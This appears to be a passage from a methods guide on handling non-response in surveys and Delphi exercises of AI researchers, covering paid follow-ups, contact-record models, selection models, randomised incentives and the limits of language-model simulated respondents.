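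The method assumes that nearly everyone in the follow-up sample answers. This table shows what happens if the organiser draws 60 of the 210 leavers and only some respond, with an average of 5.86 in each case:

| Answers from the 60 | Typical error from chance | Range if the rest could think anything |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | none (estimate 6.2) |
| 54 | 0.11 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| 45 | 0.13 | 5.4 to 6.9 |
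| 30 | 0.16 | 4.5 to 7.7 |

Chance error grows slowly as answers are lost, but the uncertainty about the people still missing grows quickly. Even with 54 answers out of 60, the range includes idea B's score of 6.0. So it is better to draw a small sample and chase everyone in it than to send another reminder to all 210. Without enough effort, a follow-up can leave most people missing, as when Müller and Bostrom got three answers from 28 non-respondents. Coppock et al. (2017) combine such a follow-up with worst-case bounds for the people who still do not answer, as in the last column.

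The main cost of following up with people who did not answer is money. AI Impacts may have paid out about $130,000 in 2023, at $50 for each of the 2,650 people who finished. If it had also sampled 200 of the 15,681 researchers who did not answer, offered them $300 each, and got answers from 140, it would have spent another $42,000 and cut the worst-case range for the 57.8% figure from 85 percentage points to about 26, plus a few points of chance error. A follow-up questionnaire can also be very short, since it needs only the questions whose answers are in dispute.

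### Late answers and contact records

Organisers who cannot afford a follow-up often compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after a reminder. If the late group is less worried about AI, they infer that people who never answered are probably even less worried. Some analysts go further and assume that everyone who never answered would have answered as the late group did.

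In the Norwegian survey, late respondents were on one question fairly similar to the people who never answered. Among people offered no payment, 65% of those who answered before a late-April reminder had held a job before the lockdown, compared with 55% of those who answered after it. The registers imply about 52% for those who never answered. On earnings, the late group was closer to the early group than to the people who never answered.

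Using people who answered late to represent those who never answered failed badly in a study of American voters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correction for nonignorable nonresponse bias in the estimation of turnout*, analysed a postal survey about the 2020 presidential election. Of 3,892 people, 1,312 answered the first invitation, 495 answered later and 2,085 never answered. Among those who answered, 85.8% said they had voted, but official turnout was 66.4%. Using the late group to represent those who never answered lowered the estimate only to 83.8%.

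Li and colleagues did much better with a model that uses the record of contact attempts. They assume that voting affects the odds of answering by the same factor at the first and second attempts. An invented example shows why that is enough. An organiser emails 1,200 researchers and sends one reminder:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first email | 150 | 180 | 45% |
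| Answered the reminder | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Never answered | 100 | 640 | 14% |
| All | 300 | 900 | 25% |

The organiser sees the first two rows and knows that 740 people never answered, but not how many of them were worried. If 100 were, then 150 of 300 worried people answered the first email (odds of 1 to 1), against 180 of 900 others (1 to 4). The reminder went to the remaining 150 worried people, of whom 50 answered (1 to 2), and 720 others, of whom 80 did (1 to 8). Both times, worried people's odds of answering were four times those of the others. No other split of the 740 makes the two ratios equal, so assuming that they are equal gives the true share of worried people, 25%. Assuming that the 740 were like the late group would have given 40%.

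However, the estimate is sensitive to the behaviour of a few people. If five more worried people had answered the reminder and nobody else had behaved differently, the estimated worried share would have been 29%.

In the American survey the model's main estimate was 66.6%, almost exactly the official turnout, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 52% to 81%. The close match was also partly luck. Some people claim to have voted when they did not, and Li and colleagues took every answer as true, so a perfect correction for non-response should have given an estimate somewhat above the official figure.

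Organisers cannot check the assumption of equal odds ratios from the survey itself. It is most plausible when the second attempt follows soon after the first and offers the same terms. Adding a payment to the reminder probably violates it, since money attracts people with little interest in the subject. Keeping the records takes almost no effort, because email software already logs who answered which message. Statisticians are extending the method. For example, *Semiparametric inference for inequality measures under nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* (2026) applies it to measures of inequality.

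### Selection models and randomised invitations

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether a person takes part and another for the person's opinion, and it allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. Analysts estimate that correlation and subtract the bias it causes.

The same answers can have many explanations. An average of 7.0 among the raters could mean that the whole field would average 7.0, or that it would average 4.0 and only enthusiasts replied. Without further information, analysts can choose between these explanations only by assuming a shape for the spread of opinions, such as a bell curve.

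Something that changes who takes part but not what they think supplies the missing information. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) gives an example from a household survey in Botswana, where about 19% of the adults contacted had no final HIV result, mostly because they refused the test. The analysts used the interviewers' experience. A more experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take the test but cannot change the result. (This works only if the agency did not send its best interviewers to the areas with the most HIV.)

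Bailey (2024), in *Randomized Response Instruments*, argues that the best approach is to create such a variable by lottery. Suppose an organiser offers a random half of 2,000 researchers $100 and the other half nothing:

| | Response rate | Average for idea A |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 10% | 7.0 |
| $100 | 20% | 6.5 |

The lottery makes the two halves alike, so without selection bias their averages would differ only by chance. The extra people whom the money attracted must have averaged (0.20 × 6.5 − 0.10 × 7.0) / 0.10 = 6.0, which is good evidence that less willing people like the idea less.

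The organiser still has to guess about the 80% who refused even with payment. If they resemble the people who came for the money, the average for the whole field is 6.1. If scores keep falling in a straight line as willingness falls, that average is 2.5. Random payments are therefore good for detecting bias but much less useful for correcting it.

Dutz and colleagues ran a Norwegian survey that randomly offered people a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a card worth about $110. Participation rose from 45.7% without an incentive to 51.6% at the highest levels, but so did the bias. Participants with the best odds were 10.8 points more likely to have had a job than the population, compared with about 6 points for those offered nothing. The true employment rate was 57%, but a straight-line model that used the random incentives estimated 77%, and a Heckman model estimated 83%.

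The models failed because people don't respond for different reasons. Some saw the invitation but thought the reward too small, and they tended to be busy people with good jobs. Others never saw it, and they were probably less likely to be employed. Payments brought in the first group and reminders brought in the second, so a model based only on the effect of payments extrapolated in the wrong direction.

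Dutz and colleagues then built a model that included both reasons for not responding. On the advice of survey staff, they assumed that 40% of people never saw any invitation. One version gave ranges that contained the true value for five of the six outcomes. A stricter version gave narrower results that were mostly close, but it estimated average monthly earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376, when the true figure was $3,096. Surveys of AI researchers probably miss people for the same two reasons. A senior engineer may see no reason to spend 16 minutes for $50, and a student's invitation may go to spam.

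Non-response can also bias a survey in opposite directions for different groups. *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (Bailey, 2024) studied this using random variation in a 2019 American poll. Non-response may have lowered measured support for Donald Trump among Democrats and raised it among Republicans. White Democrats who answered were much more liberal on race than those who did not.

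AI Impacts could check for selection bias with data it already has, by comparing what the paid and unpaid groups answered in its 2023 test of a $50 payment. With perhaps 100 to 200 replies in each group, the comparison would detect only a large difference. Randomly varying the payment is fairly safe, but randomly varying whether the invitation mentions catastrophe could change people's answers as well as their willingness to reply.

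### Language models in place of people

Some researchers ask language models to answer for people who are missing, or for everyone. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a Delphi study in which a single OpenAI model played all the experts, each with a randomly assigned nationality, education and field. The study lists the absence of drop-out among the advantages. It also repeated the whole process three times, but repetition can show only whether the model's answers are consistent, and they also need to match those of real people.

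*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how many random respondents a model is worth, a kind of effective sample size. It tested sixteen models on 961 older survey questions and on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after every model's training had ended. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older surveys and 7 to 49 on the new polls. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points.

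Asking several models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the older questions, all sixteen models together were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, while the best model alone matched a sample of 23. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is no sign that they are right.

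Real answers help much more. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, the strongest model did as follows:

| What the model received | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 31 |
| Also real results for three other questions from the same poll | 38 |
| Also real results for half the poll | 50 |
| A question about one subgroup, such as young voters | 27 |
| The same, with the real result for the whole population | 163 |

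The approach in the last row requires an accurate result for the whole population, which an exercise with heavy drop-out lacks. If the organiser gives the model the skewed results of the 90 raters, its predictions will probably be skewed too.

Models make larger errors for some groups than for others. Even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys covering Africa and Latin America and on a set of global opinion questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore that found much lower accuracy for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

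Models also exaggerate how much groups differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared answers from four models, the strongest of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real answers from the United States and 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. An organiser who simulated the missing industry researchers might likewise get an exaggerated picture of their views. No model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple lookup of what people with the same demographic traits usually say.

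Simulated people also combine opinions in unrealistic ways. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared simulated and real people's complete sets of 100 answers. In the main tests, the sets from all six models resembled real ones less closely than sets made by drawing each answer separately from the human totals. Simulated votes would therefore be a poor basis for finding the opinion groups that Polis looks for.

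None of these tests involved AI researchers. A model's training data may include published surveys of them, but those surveys reflect the people who replied. The views of researchers who never answer a survey or post an opinion are largely absent from the data.

The safest way to use predictions is to correct them with a few real answers, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts that all 210 leavers would give idea A an average of 6.5. The organiser then pays a random 30 of them to answer. The model had predicted an average of 6.6 for those 30, but their real average is 5.9. Its predictions were 0.7 too high, so the organiser subtracts 0.7 from 6.5 and gets a corrected average of 5.8. The method is sound even with a bad model, though the estimate is less precise. The 30 must be chosen at random, because correcting with the 90 raters who stayed would assume that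 the model makes the same errors about them as about the leavers.

The method gave modest gains when Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried it on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. Conventional machine-learning predictions raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. For people who skip single questions, *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) used models to fill in more than five million answers in four opinion surveys. It found that standard accuracy scores were a poor measure of how useful the filled-in answers were for the analysis.

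Models are more useful at the idea stage. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), simulated participants listed the possible consequences of four AI products, including a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. They produced 103 distinct risks, covering a wider range than the lists from 42 experts and 42 members of the public who did the same exercise. Seven senior specialists reviewed 85 of the simulated risks and still added 19 that were missing. An organiser who fears that the people who stayed away would have raised different ideas could add a model's suggestions to the list and leave the scoring to people.

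### Which method suits which exercise

| Exercise | What to do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study that loses under a tenth of its raters | Worst-case bounds for every item | An hour or two of calculation |
| Idea and rating stages with heavy drop-out | Tipping points, then a paid follow-up of 30 to 60 leavers on the closest items | $3,000 to $12,000 at $100 to $200 each |
| Email survey of thousands of researchers | Random payments and contact records from the start, then a well-paid follow-up of 100 to 200 people | Tens of thousands of dollars |
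| Open consultation | A separate random sample with the same questions | The price of a poll |
| Any exercise that may have missed ideas | Suggestions from a language model, scored by people | Small |

An organiser with the resources for only one of these should usually choose the follow-up, because it replaces guesses about the people who dropped out with their own answers. It is practical even for small exercises, because if a Delphi study has lost twelve people, somebody can telephone all of them.

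Open consultations are the hardest case, because without a list of invited people there is nobody to follow up. *Advanced Topics in Weighting*, a set of course notes, explains why a small random invitation is better than a large open one. If ten pupils volunteer from a school assembly of 1,000, they will be the ten keenest on the subject. If 20 pupils are picked at random and ten of them volunteer, those ten will be the keener half of a much more ordinary group.

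The organiser has to set up random payments and contact records before sending the first invitation. A follow-up can wait until the results are in, provided they have kept everyone's address and permission to use it.
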